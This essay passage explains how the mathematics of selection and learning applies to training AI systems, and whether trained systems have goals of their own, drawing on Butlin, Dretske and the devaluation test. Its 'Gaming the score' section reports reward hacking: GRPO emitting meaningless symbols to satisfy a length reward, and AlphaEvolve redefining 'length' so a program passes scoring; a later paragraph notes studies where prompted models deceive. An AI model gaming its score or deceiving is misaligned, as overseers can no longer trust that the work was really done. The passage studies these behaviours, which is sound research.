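Biologists call this the *replicator equation*. In their version, p is the share of a population with a certain trait, and the payoff is reproductive fitness. Börgers and Sarin proved that as the step size shrinks, the learner's erratic path converges to the smooth path of the replicator equation, so in that limit the same equation describes how an individual's habits change and how a population's make-up changes.

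The link extends to a version of Q-learning, the method that trained the lamp robot. Garrido-Merchán gives the result for a learner that updates the estimates for all its actions at once and usually picks the better ones. Its policy follows the replicator equation plus a second term that pushes the actions' probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps a population varied. The formula is an approximation for ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the estimate for the action taken.

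These results hold in the limit of small steps, and Börgers and Sarin's result also covers only a fixed stretch of time. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) shows how much can change with larger steps. It compares three processes that all become the replicator equation when the steps are tiny: a model of competing genotypes, a model of people imitating those who do better, and a standard learning algorithm called exponential weights. The players chose between two options, each with a payoff that fell as more players chose it.

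In this game, the replicator equation always settles at an equilibrium, and so does the biological model at any step size. Imitation with large steps can settle, become unstable or turn chaotic, depending on where the equilibrium lies. Under exponential weights, large enough steps make every equilibrium unstable and almost always lead to chaos. A process can therefore share its limiting equation with natural selection and still never reach the state that selection would reach.

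### Why the common form is not a common goal

At the end of the derivation, Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". He thinks its value lies in showing how methods from different fields relate. The derivation assumes nothing about where the changes come from, so the Price equation also fits cases where nobody would look for a goal.

Suppose waves carry the smaller pebbles off a beach and grind down the rest, changing the average pebble size. The first part of the equation is positive because larger pebbles are more likely to remain, and the second is negative because grinding makes every pebble smaller. The beach has a covariance, a force and a bias, even though it has no goal of collecting large pebbles.

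The equation explains improvement only when combined with a further fact, such as that versions leave copies in proportion to their performance. In training, that fact is that the program measures a score and uses it to change the weights. The feedback definition of a goal depends on this loop of measurement and adjustment. Finding the loop requires inspecting the program, because the equation also holds for the beach, which has no such loop.

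Even when the loop exists, the update need not contain anything that represents the outcome. In the example, the best value of θ is 3, but neither the gradient step nor selection uses that value. The gradient step at θ = 1 depends only on the slope there, which is 4. If performance were 2 + 4θ, a straight line with no maximum, the slope would still be 4 and the step would be identical. Selection among the three versions would barely change, moving the average by 0.00444 instead of 0.00445.

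Unlike a plain gradient step, Newton's method combines slope and curvature to calculate, in effect, where the maximum would be if the curve kept its present shape, and then moves there. This calculation arguably represents an endpoint. But Frank's formula covers both methods equally well, so fitting the formula cannot be what makes a process represent its goal.

A better argument for seeing purpose in the mathematics is that the updates solve an optimisation problem, but the same is true of many processes in physics. Frank points out that every learning algorithm has to balance improvement against how far the weights move, and that the product of metric and force is the best solution to this problem. An agent that wanted the most improvement for the least movement would therefore choose an update of this form. The path of a thrown stone also solves an optimisation problem, known as the principle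 of least action, and Frank's two papers draw on the same family of principles. Whitelam and colleagues adapted their proof from an earlier result about particles, replacing a particle's position with the weights and the force field around it with the loss. Their equation also describes a grain of dust sinking through thick fluid while molecules knock it about, which is similar to the ball in the bowl.

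The shared mathematics describes how scores change weights. It leaves open whether anything pursues the score and what the finished network will be like. Experiments that train the same design by different methods show how much the finished networks can vary.

### One robot controller, two methods

In *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, Meeden (1996) trained the same small network by a form of gradient descent and by a genetic algorithm. The network steered a modified toy car in a box with a light in one corner. The car had to keep moving, avoid the walls, and alternate between approaching the light and retreating from it. One input, which Meeden calls the goal, was +1 when the car should approach and −1 when it should retreat. Meeden trained the network in a simulator built from measurements of the real car.

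The gradient method used *back-propagation*, the standard way of calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. The program rewarded or punished the network after every action. A reward adjusted the weights to make that action more likely in the same situation, and a punishment adjusted them towards the opposite action. The genetic algorithm kept fifty networks, scored each on six runs of twenty actions, and replaced lower-scoring networks with mutated copies of higher-scoring ones. Meeden left out crossover because it did not help and often made the networks worse. The genetic algorithm could use up to 15 million simulated actions, twenty times the limit for back-propagation.

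Meeden ran each method ten times under three conditions, and left out a few runs that never reached a reasonable level. In the first condition, the network had the goal input, and each action brought feedback on whether the light readings were changing in the right direction. In the second, the goal input was always zero. In the third, the network had the goal input again, but feedback about the light came only when the car had reached its target reading.

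| Condition | Actions punished: back-propagation | Actions punished: genetic algorithm | Steps to target: back-propagation | Steps to target: genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 24.2% | 33.3% | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| No goal input | 49.0% | 45.5% | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| Delayed feedback about the light | 66.7% | 36.7% | 33.3 | 14.3 |

Untrained networks were punished for about 93 per cent of their actions and needed about 43 steps. Back-propagation did better at avoiding punishment when every action brought informative feedback, and much worse when the feedback came late. The delay did little harm to the genetic algorithm because it used only the total for a whole test.

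Back-propagation and the genetic algorithm also produced different kinds of controller. With full information, every successful network trained by back-propagation used one set of movements to approach the light and another to retreat, such as curving forwards to the left and then backwards to the left. Seven of the eight from the genetic algorithm used a single manoeuvre for both, usually a turn in two or more stages that worked whichever way the car needed to face. They reached the targets about as quickly as the back-propagation networks, but often moved against the light readings on the way.

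Without the goal input, three of the ten back-propagation networks developed a substitute that nobody had designed, an internal unit that tracked the phase of the task. This unit stayed at its maximum most of the time and dropped sharply just as the car completed an approach, but it also gave several false signals. These three networks needed 20 steps on average to reach a target, compared with 30 for the other seven.

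The cause of these differences is uncertain. The genetic algorithm gave 50 points for reaching a target and 5 for moving the right way, while back-propagation treated all rewards alike. The two methods therefore differed in their training objectives as well as in how they used them, and the difference in objectives alone might explain why the evolved controllers incurred more punishments along the way.

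### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning in language models

The evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues used on language models is close in form to the Price equation. At each step, it adds random noise to copies of the model's weights, scores each copy, and moves the original weights by the average of score times noise. After the program subtracts the average score, this quantity is the covariance of score and noise, which corresponds to the selection term in the Price equation. The researchers mainly compared the strategy with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. In GRPO, one model answers each question several times, and gradient descent makes the answers that scored above average more likely.

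On the number puzzle, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across seven models. GRPO raised it by about 21 points, and PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, by 17.9. The smallest model, with half a billion weights, improved from 0.1 to 14.4 per cent accuracy with the evolution strategy but never passed 0.5 per cent with reinforcement learning.

Later work has not confirmed such a large advantage. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO, on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by a few points. On the number puzzle, the Llama model with one billion weights scored about the same with the evolution strategy in both studies, at 16.8 and 15.2 per cent.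 With GRPO it reached at most 14.5 per cent in the first study and 37.6 per cent in the second. For this model at least, the original result seems to come more from weak reinforcement-learning runs than from any special strength of the evolution strategy.

Networks with similar accuracy can also have very different weights. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used both methods to train a model with four billion weights on four tasks in turn. After the first task, the number puzzle, accuracy was 75.1 per cent with the evolution strategy and 74.5 per cent with GRPO. But the evolution strategy had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, and in an almost unrelated direction. Even so, models whose weights lay on a straight line between the two solutions performed about as well as either.

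Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most changes to a very large network barely affect its performance on the task, so the scores don't restrain movement in those directions, and noise accumulates there. They predict that the squared distance grows as α²dT/N, where α is the step size (0.00075 in their experiment), d the number of weights (about four billion), T the number of steps (100) and N the number of noisy copies (30). The formula gives a distance of 87 for these settings, and they measured 87.3. In Frank's terms, nearly all of the movement comes from noise and very little from the force, which produces the improvement on the task.

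Researchers disagree about whether this drift does harm. Abdi and colleagues found that performance on an unrelated test fell by about 10 per cent during training with the evolution strategy and held steady with GRPO. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, general knowledge declined under the evolution strategy, but the ability to follow instructions improved. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and blamed the earlier losses on overfitting to small training sets.

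Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO produced the larger gains when a model had one attempt at each problem, but that models trained with the evolution strategy were more likely to find at least one correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Both methods rewarded correct answers, but GRPO tended to concentrate the model on fewer ways of answering.

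### Gaming the score

Qiu and colleagues also tested for *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They trained a model with seven billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned the full reward.

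With little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. A larger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no penalty, reached similar or higher rewards, and did not produce nonsense in any of its eight runs, four at each of two settings.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the methods differ because they optimise slightly different things. GRPO improves the score of one set of weights, while an evolution strategy improves the average score of many noisy copies of those weights. A trick that works only with very particular weights does badly on that average. GRPO also makes random choices at every word, which gives it more chances to find a symbol that games the score. They present this wider account as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence, and their test covered only one model and one task.

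Evolution does not always resist reward hacking. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes such hacks as "a frequent failure pattern". AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs, using a language model to propose the mutations. One user reported that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In this system, a single edit can introduce a complete loophole, and selection then copies the edited program exactly. Its score is not averaged with those of slightly different programs, so the protection that Qiu and colleagues describe would not apply.

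## Whether a training history gives a system goals of its own

The mathematics shared by the three training processes describes how a score changes a system, but it gives no standard by which the finished system can succeed or fail. The system's behaviour doesn't provide one either. For example, nothing the jammed thermostat does makes 20 degrees the wrong temperature.

Some philosophers look for the standard in a system's past. On this view, a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, since animals have hearts today only because earlier hearts pumped blood. Training is also a history in which some features last and others disappear because of their effects. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that training can give a machine goals, but only if it takes a particular form, as reinforcement learning does and learning from labelled examples (*supervised learning*)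 does not.

### How a history creates a function

According to the *selected-effects theory*, if a part of an organism exists because selection favoured a certain activity, then that activity is the part's function. Butlin cites the philosopher Justin Garson for the theory and calls it a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. On this theory, the heart's function is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped earlier animals to survive. Hearts also make a thumping sound, but this is not a function because the sound did not help those animals to survive. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood, but performs it badly. Ruth Millikan and others have used the same idea to explain how a state of mind can represent the world correctly or incorrectly.

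The reference to selection matters because an effect can explain why a thing is there without being its function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why the thing is there. Christopher Boorse replied with the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The poisoning explains why the leak is still there, but nobody thinks it is the leak's function. Hearts, unlike the leak, spread through a population because animals with better hearts left more offspring.

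Learning does not quite fit this pattern, because it changes an individual rather than a population. Nicholas Shea (2018) therefore lists several processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, instead of giving a single general rule. Shea includes learning because it too builds complex systems that can reliably bring about an outcome in varied conditions. Butlin adds that the ability to learn always comes from natural selection or a designer, and so has a function itself; the gas leak has no such origin.

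Butlin describes selection and learning with the same five elements: an entity whose features can change, an environment, inputs from the environment, outputs that affect it, and feedback that determines which features last. In evolution, the entity is a population and the features are its members' traits. In training, the entity can be a network and the features are its weights. Gradient descent, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning can all create functions in this way. But a heart has a function without being an agent, so having a goal must require more than having a function.

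### Dretske's conditions

Butlin starts from the theory of Fred Dretske, for whom an action is behaviour that thought governs. Dretske holds that only learning can put thought in charge. An output of type B is an action if an internal state of type R causes it and three conditions hold:

- States of type R are correlated with some feature of the environment, E.
- The system learns to produce B when it is in a state of type R.
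- It learns this partly because states of type R are correlated with E.

Dretske discusses a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird happens to peck at a pellet, the pellet tastes good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. From then on, the visual state causes pecking because it correlates with red pellets. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird acts on something like a belief.

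AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions, under which its labelling of a picture counts as an action. During training, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories for each picture, and gradient descent then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. If some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas, training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation.

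Butlin thinks this shows that the conditions are too weak, since AlexNet classifies images but does not pursue anything. Dretske would have resisted the result for another reason. He believed that intelligence has to come from learning and that artificial things are not products of learning, so he thought genuine artificial intelligence was impossible. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's own work mentions learning in neural networks.

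### How a late reward reaches an early action

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN (Deep Q-Network), a system that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the screen's pixels as input, chose among the moves a human player could make, and received changes in the game score as its reward. Its developers trained it separately on each game.

AlexNet's feedback gave the correct answer for each picture, and its own answer didn't affect which picture came next. DQN's feedback never gave the correct move. Each move also affected what appeared on the screen afterwards, so a move that scored nothing could still be necessary for reaching the part of the game with the most points.

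A small invented game shows how Q-learning, the method behind DQN, handles such moves. The first screen offers a coin and a key. Taking the coin scores 1 point and ends the round. Taking the key scores nothing but leads to a second screen, where opening a locked door scores 10 points and ends the round.

The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. After each action, it calculates an error:

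error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is the discount factor, set at 0.9. The program then adds part of the error, in this example half, to Q(s, a). All estimates start at zero, and no future reward counts once the round is over. The table shows three rounds in which the program takes the key and opens the door.

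| Round | Error for taking the key | New estimate for the key | Error for opening the door | New estimate for the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

In the first round, only the door earns credit. In the second, taking the key leads to a situation with an estimate of 5, so the error for the key is 0.9 × 5. This raises the key's estimate to 2.25, already above the coin's maximum of 1. Over further rounds, the estimates approach 9 for the key and 10 for the door. The program comes to choose the key over the coin, although taking the key has never scored a point.

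Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* when the system produces an output because it contributes to good performance over a whole episode, for example by making later rewards possible. AlexNet and DQN differ in what their training feedback covered, not in their use of gradient descent, which adjusted the weights of both.

### From functions to goals

Butlin's argument has six steps:

1. An agent's activity can succeed or fail by some standard that is not arbitrary. A glacier changes its surroundings, but it cannot do so correctly or incorrectly.
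2. A history of selection or learning can create such standards, as it does for hearts and for the weights of trained networks.
3. A function alone does not make something an agent. The heart has a function, and so does AlexNet.
4. A goal sets a standard for what a whole system does over a series of exchanges with its environment. A history creates a standard of this kind only if it favours outputs for what they contribute to success over the series.
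5. Reinforcement learning favours outputs in this way, and supervised learning does not.
6. DQN therefore has a goal and is an agent, while AlexNet has only functions.

The resulting definition has two parts. First, an agent gives different outputs for at least some different inputs, partly because it has learned to. Second, the process that produces these outputs is sensitive to instrumental value, which means that it is influenced by information about how outputs change later inputs, and that it works to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes. The learning and the sensitivity must belong to the same process. A robot following a route that a programmer wrote for one particular maze would not qualify, because it learned none of the route, even though every turn helps it reach the exit.

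The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. In its favour, DQN may make a move because of what it leads to many moves later, and only the system as a whole plays through to that point, whereas each of AlexNet's answers is right or wrong on its own. But a critic could say that AlexNet has a very short-term goal, to name what is in the picture. Butlin's main reason for denying this is that people do not naturally describe an image classifier as an agent, and he sets out to support that impression with a theory. He also proposes an independent test, though he does not carry it out: the account would gain support if it counted most animals as agents but excluded most other organisms and the parts of organisms.

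This sense of "goal" does not require the system to have an end in mind or to control its behaviour by comparing outcomes, so the lamp robot's table of habits qualifies. Butlin also identifies the goal with greater reward, which settles by definition whether a system trained on reward comes to pursue reward, a question other writers leave open.

### Bandits, planners and copies

In a *bandit problem*, a system repeatedly chooses among several slot machines that pay out at random, and has to learn which pays best. Programmers often use reinforcement learning for this, but Butlin does not generally count the resulting systems as agents, because choosing one machine does not change what the system faces next. In simple bandit methods, a programmer writes the rule for trying unfamiliar machines. The system has therefore not learned to explore for the sake of later rewards, even though one might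 object that trying a machine to gain information for later choices looks instrumental.

A planner that receives its model of the world from a programmer also fails to count as an agent, because it learns nothing. R-Max is a reinforcement-learning method that builds its own tables of where each action leads and what reward each situation brings. It then looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. A system that uses R-Max counts as an agent for Butlin, although it may do exactly the same calculation as the planner. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) goes further and argues that systems that search ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons.

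The supervised copy is a harder case. If engineers know which move a reinforcement-learning system makes in every situation, they can train a second network to reproduce those moves, using them as labels. The two systems then behave identically. In the lamp world, the copy would be the robot with a teacher, and the teacher would be another robot that had learned from reward. Butlin counts only the original as an agent. The value of reaching the lamp helps explain the copy's moves, but only because it explains where the labels came from. The copy's own training would have worked the same way even if the labelled moves had not led to the lamp.

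Language models that have only been pretrained fail for a similar reason. During pretraining, a model's prediction of the next token has no effect on the text that follows. When people later use the model to write long passages, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Butlin points out that choosing tokens for their later effects would then be useful, but that nothing in the model's training could have taught it to do so. Even a translation program that compares several complete sentences before choosing one does not qualify, because it does not choose it for its effect on future inputs. A chatbot could qualify if it predicted how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluated the resulting conversations, and chose its reply accordingly.

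Engineers often stop training once a system performs well enough. For Butlin, whether the system is an agent depends on how its outputs came about. A DQN therefore remains an agent after training stops, since learning still explains what it does, and a new one becomes an agent gradually as learning explains more of its moves. Under some other theories of agency, a system would stop being an agent when it could no longer learn.

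### A controller bred by a genetic algorithm

Butlin does not discuss genetic algorithms, so what follows extends his account. Suppose a hundred networks each play the game with the coin and the key once. Fifty take the coin and score 1, and fifty take the key, open the door and score 10. If the program copies the networks in proportion to their total scores, which are the only information it receives about them, about 91 per cent of the next generation will take the key.

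The closest method that Butlin accepts is *Monte Carlo control*. A system follows one policy for many rounds and records the total reward that followed each action in each situation. It averages these totals, changes its policy to favour the actions with higher averages, and repeats. After the same hundred rounds, its averages would be 10 for the key and 1 for the coin. It never records that the key leads to the door. Butlin accepts the method because what an action leads to affects the total reward that follows, and that total affects how the system changes.

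The same reasoning applies to the genetic algorithm. Taking the key leads to the door, the door raises the total, and the total determines which networks leave copies. Butlin's general thesis also allows for a history of "learning or selection", which seems to cover the bred controller.

Other parts of the account count against the genetic algorithm. Butlin writes that a system with goals stores information about how inputs relate to later feedback, and uses that information to change itself. Monte Carlo control keeps a separate average for each action in each situation, while the genetic algorithm keeps one score per network, which does not show whether the key or something else produced it. The algorithm also changes the population and not the network that plays the game, so if anything has learned, it is the population together with the program that scores and copies its networks.

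Accepting the bred controller as an agent could also mean accepting some plants, because natural selection works from totals too. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, has flowers that change colour at the height of summer. If the new colour affects which pollinators visit next, selection may have favoured the change for its effect on the plant's later inputs, and the plant would be an agent by the same standard. Dretske required learning partly to avoid results like this. It is therefore more consistent to say that the bred controller has functions but no goal of its own. This implies that two networks could make the same moves, with the same payoffs in their histories, and differ in whether they have a goal.

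An evolution strategy like the one Qiu and colleagues used is an intermediate case. It also uses total scores, but it adjusts a central set of weights that people then use. The system that changes is therefore also the system that acts, which removes one of the two reasons for excluding the bred controller.

### Objections to relying on the past

The supervised copy raises the question of why history should matter if two systems are disposed to do exactly the same things. Butlin replies that an action is an output with a certain kind of cause, so a theory of action has to consider causes. He adds that theories based only on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither reasons much about a particular output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

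The second reply depends on agreeing that DQN is an agent. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), for example, defines an agent by its present ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. R-Max and a planner given its model by a programmer would seem to have this ability, but a DQN that only estimates the value of each move would not. A theory of present abilities can therefore draw a clear line between agents and other systems, but in a different place. Only the present matters for predicting what a system will do, and a perfect copy of a dangerous system is just as dangerous. History is more relevant to whether the system's behaviour counts as success or failure by its own standard.

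Distillation, the last step in training DeepSeek-V4, may have produced an actual copy of this kind. If it used only the outputs of the reinforcement-trained experts as labels, the final model would be related to the experts as Butlin's copy is to the original. If instead the model learned from the consequences of its own outputs, the comparison would be weaker.

Daniel Dennett challenged the learning requirement by asking why evolution or design could not connect an internal state to behaviour just as well. A bird that hatches already disposed to peck at red pellets behaves like the bird that learned to, but by Dretske's conditions its pecking is not an action. Butlin first answers that without the requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents, though he admits this answer is unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent also needs some independence from what its designers knew. Dung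 gives a similar reason for treating learning as part of autonomy: if a system's responses are mostly built in, its designer still largely controls what it does. This reasoning works better for machines than for the bird, which has no designer. Butlin leaves the full defence of the requirement for elsewhere.

In the swampman case, an exact replica of a living adult human forms in a swamp by pure chance. It walks, talks and appears to make plans, but it has no history of learning or selection. On Butlin's account, it would not be an agent at first, and he accepts this conclusion. Readers who find the conclusion absurd have a reason to reject the whole approach. The case has little bearing on ordinary copies of trained networks, though, because their weights still result from the original training.

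Some AI researchers doubt that reinforcement learning and supervised learning differ as much as the account requires. The forum post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* considers a simulated robot that learns a backflip from rewards. With enough time and skill, people could have labelled the right movements, so the reward may only be a convenient way to provide feedback in more situations. The post acknowledges that in many reinforcement-learning methods a policy's current behaviour affects its later training data, but does not treat this as strong evidence that the policy will be more like an agent. Another post, *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, focuses on the task. In a game with thousands of moves before any reward, a successful policy has to consist almost entirely of intermediate steps, whereas a predictor graded at once has no incentive to take any. Both points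 can be true, since the length of the task may explain why behaviour looks purposeful even if labels could have taught the same behaviour.

### Language models after reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common form of training after pretraining, people's judgements of a model's replies supply the reward. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding that a model does nothing but predict tokens just because it was first trained to do so. Later training gives it further functions, and even the first objective does not fully describe what the finished system does.

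Several philosophers hold that these further functions concern the world outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that RLHF can give some models the links to the world that meaning requires, because training on people's preferences favours internal states that help to produce, among other things, accurate statements. *Are language models rational?* (2024) likewise describes the internal states of such models as aiming at the reward used in later training, not only at assigning the right probabilities to tokens. These arguments concern functions and meaning, but Butlin's account also requires that training has been sensitive to what an output leads to.

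In his later paper *The Agency in Language Agents* (2025), Butlin concludes that RLHF does provide this sensitivity, but only within a single reply. The Sorbonne Université course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise the reasoning. Each token in a reply becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the whole reply, so training can favour an opening word because of the reply it leads to. But this training deals with one prompt at a time, so it would not reward a model for asking a question that improved its answer three turns later.

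GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method used in several of the experiments with language models, resembles Monte Carlo control in that it uses the score of a complete answer to change the probability of each token in that answer, without tracking which tokens mattered. Butlin's acceptance of Monte Carlo methods therefore matters a good deal for language models.

Not all training is limited to single replies. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Butlin co-wrote, notes that researchers have used language models as the starting point for agents trained to write proofs or computer code. A coding agent that runs a test and reads the result changes its own next input in a much clearer sense than a chatbot that adds a word to a sentence. If the agent's reward depends on whether the finished program works, training can favour running the test because of what the agent does with the result.

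Butlin's later paper also allows for learning that doesn't change the weights. A *language agent* combines a language model with other software, such as a memory and a way of acting. In one well-known experiment, 25 of them were characters in a simulated town called Smallville. At each step, the software prompted the model with a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories to generate the character's next action. A character with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party invited others and collected their suggestions. According to the Sorbonne Université slides, Butlin counts these characters as agents because their memories and reflections let them learn which actions serve their goals. He calls a plain chatbot without further training a borderline case because its status depends on how systematically it can learn from the text it is given.

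Having goals in this sense does not mean having desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some language agents plausibly have both beliefs and desires. Butlin disagrees, partly because of the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he comes across, but sees no point in doing so and has no other concern connected with the urge. Butlin thinks that a desire must play a part in practical reasoning, and that a system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. The Smallville characters fail the second condition because the designers chose their goals, and the characters' reflections changed their memories but not their goals. "Goals of its own" can therefore mean either that training has given a system a standard that applies to its behaviour as a whole, or that the system forms and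 revises its aims for itself. Butlin's 2022 argument supports only the first.

Other philosophers require the second, or something close to it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that a language model generates its own norms or goals, in keeping with Barandiaran's earlier view that an agent's standard has to come from the agent itself. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system, and treats whether a system has such an objective as a question for experiment. In many tests, researchers put an objective into the prompt and the model then deceives someone to achieve it. The prompted objective explains the deception, so the test gives no reason to suppose that the model had an objective of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment avoids this problem.

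Butlin's account avoids part of the difficulty because developers know how they trained a model. But a model's weights combine the effects of every stage of training, and only some of those stages can create goals. In his talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin discusses internal states that language models seem to use to represent things as good or bad, and that affect, for example, which tasks they choose. He thinks these states come more from learning to model characters in text than from reinforcement learning. If he is right, some of a model's most goal-like behaviour may come from pretraining, the stage that his 2022 account excludes.

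## Whether ends and means are set together

Butlin's account attributes goals to some trained systems but leaves open whether those goals arise together with the means of reaching them. In early problem-solving programs, they do not. Newell and Simon (1976), who wrote some of the first of these programs, define a problem as a test for solutions and a way of generating candidates. Whoever states the problem supplies the test, and the program searches for a candidate that passes it.

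Their method of *means-ends analysis* guides this search. The program finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, looks up an action that reduces that kind of difference, and tries to apply it. If something blocks the action, removing the obstacle becomes a smaller goal, or subgoal. Suppose a robot has to reach a treasure in the next room, but the door is locked. The program makes unlocking the door a subgoal, and fetching the key another. It therefore sets some ends for itself, but only as steps towards the treasure, and nothing in the search could lead it to replace the treasure with a better goal.

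The philosopher Michael Bratman describes a similar order in people, except that the person chooses the end. People first deliberate about what to do. Once they form an intention, they stop deliberating about that and work out how to do it. Someone who has decided to fly to a conference on Monday has to choose a flight, but no longer considers other plans for that day. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that it is rational to resist reopening such decisions, because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with one another.

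This view also shaped AI research. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed an artificial agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it does. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) teach the same two stages in their course material, in which deliberation produces intentions and means-ends reasoning produces plans.

### Three versions of the thesis and a rival position

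The thesis that trained systems work differently has three versions, and one position rejects it:

- *Fixed score*: the designer chooses the loss, fitness function or reward, and training finds only the means. This is the position that rejects the thesis.
- *Joint training*: one training process shapes both what the system treats as worth reaching and how it gets there.
- *Joint choice*: the running system picks an outcome and a route to it in a single calculation.
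- *Self-revision*: the system changes its own standard of success.

In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) defends something close to the fixed-score position. Aristotle distinguished natural things such as oaks, whose ends come from within, from artefacts such as beds, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. Fourie classes AI systems as artefacts because design, training and deployment impose their ends from outside.

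The designer can fix the training objective completely, but training still determines what the finished system pursues, because it produces the policy. The view that the end is fixed in advance is therefore compatible with the view that ends and means are learned together, if the first concerns the training objective and the second concerns the learned goal.

### The devaluation test

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it wants the food, or only because pressing has paid off before. The two look the same, so psychologists separate them with a *devaluation test*:

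1. Train the rat to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, make the food unattractive, for instance by letting the rat eat it and then making the rat ill.
3. Return the rat to the lever, but deliver no food.

The last step matters because a rat that received the food again could learn that pressing now has a bad result. Without food, a rat would press less only if it combined what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found that rats did press less. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*.

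Reinforcement learning has a similar division. A *model-free* learner, such as Q-learning, stores how good each action is but not where it leads. A *model-based* learner stores where actions lead and what the outcomes are worth, and calculates each action's value from these. Daw notes in *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* that the leading theory of the brain chemical dopamine is model-free, with animals learning sequences of actions "without any search at all". Model-based learning reintroduces a search like the one in Newell and Simon's programs.

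The game with the coin and the key can serve as a devaluation test if the 10 points come from a treasure behind the door. The discount factor is again 0.9. After long training, a model-free learner estimates the value of the coin at 1, the key at 9 and the door at 10. A model-based learner has stored that the key leads to the door, the door leads to the treasure and the treasure is worth 10. It calculates a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the key, so it takes the key, as the model-free learner does.

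Now suppose the treasure has become harmful, with a value of −5, and both learners receive it several times outside the game. The model-based learner changes one stored number. Back in the game, it calculates 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 for the key and takes the coin. The model-free learner has neither taken the key nor opened the door since the treasure became harmful, so its estimates for both are unchanged and it takes the key.

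If play continues with the harmful treasure behind the door, and each update again corrects half the error, the model-free learner needs four bad rounds before it switches:

| Round | Estimate for the key at the start | Estimate for the door at the start | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | Key |
| 2 | 9 | 2.5 | Key |
| 3 | 5.63 | −1.25 | Key |
| 4 | 2.25 | −3.13 | Key |
| 5 | −0.28 | −4.06 | Coin |

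The model-free learner fails because training has combined the treasure's worth (the end) and the fact that the key leads to it (the means) into a single estimate of 9. The learner cannot change one without relearning the other. This is a problem for the view that joint training is a sign of goal-directedness. Psychologists call an action goal-directed only if the animal keeps what an outcome is worth separate from how to get it, and they call it a habit when the two are thoroughly fused.

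Passing the test does not prove that a system plans at the moment of choice. A model-free learner could pass by replaying old moves between rounds and updating its estimates from them. A *successor representation*, which stores the situations that tend to follow each action and weights them by their current value, would also pass, because it too computes 0.9 × −5. But suppose the treasure keeps its value of 10 and the door now opens onto an empty room, which the learner discovers by starting a round at the door. A full model would immediately lower the key's value to zero, but a successor representation learned step by step would still link the key to the treasure, so the learner would keep taking the key.

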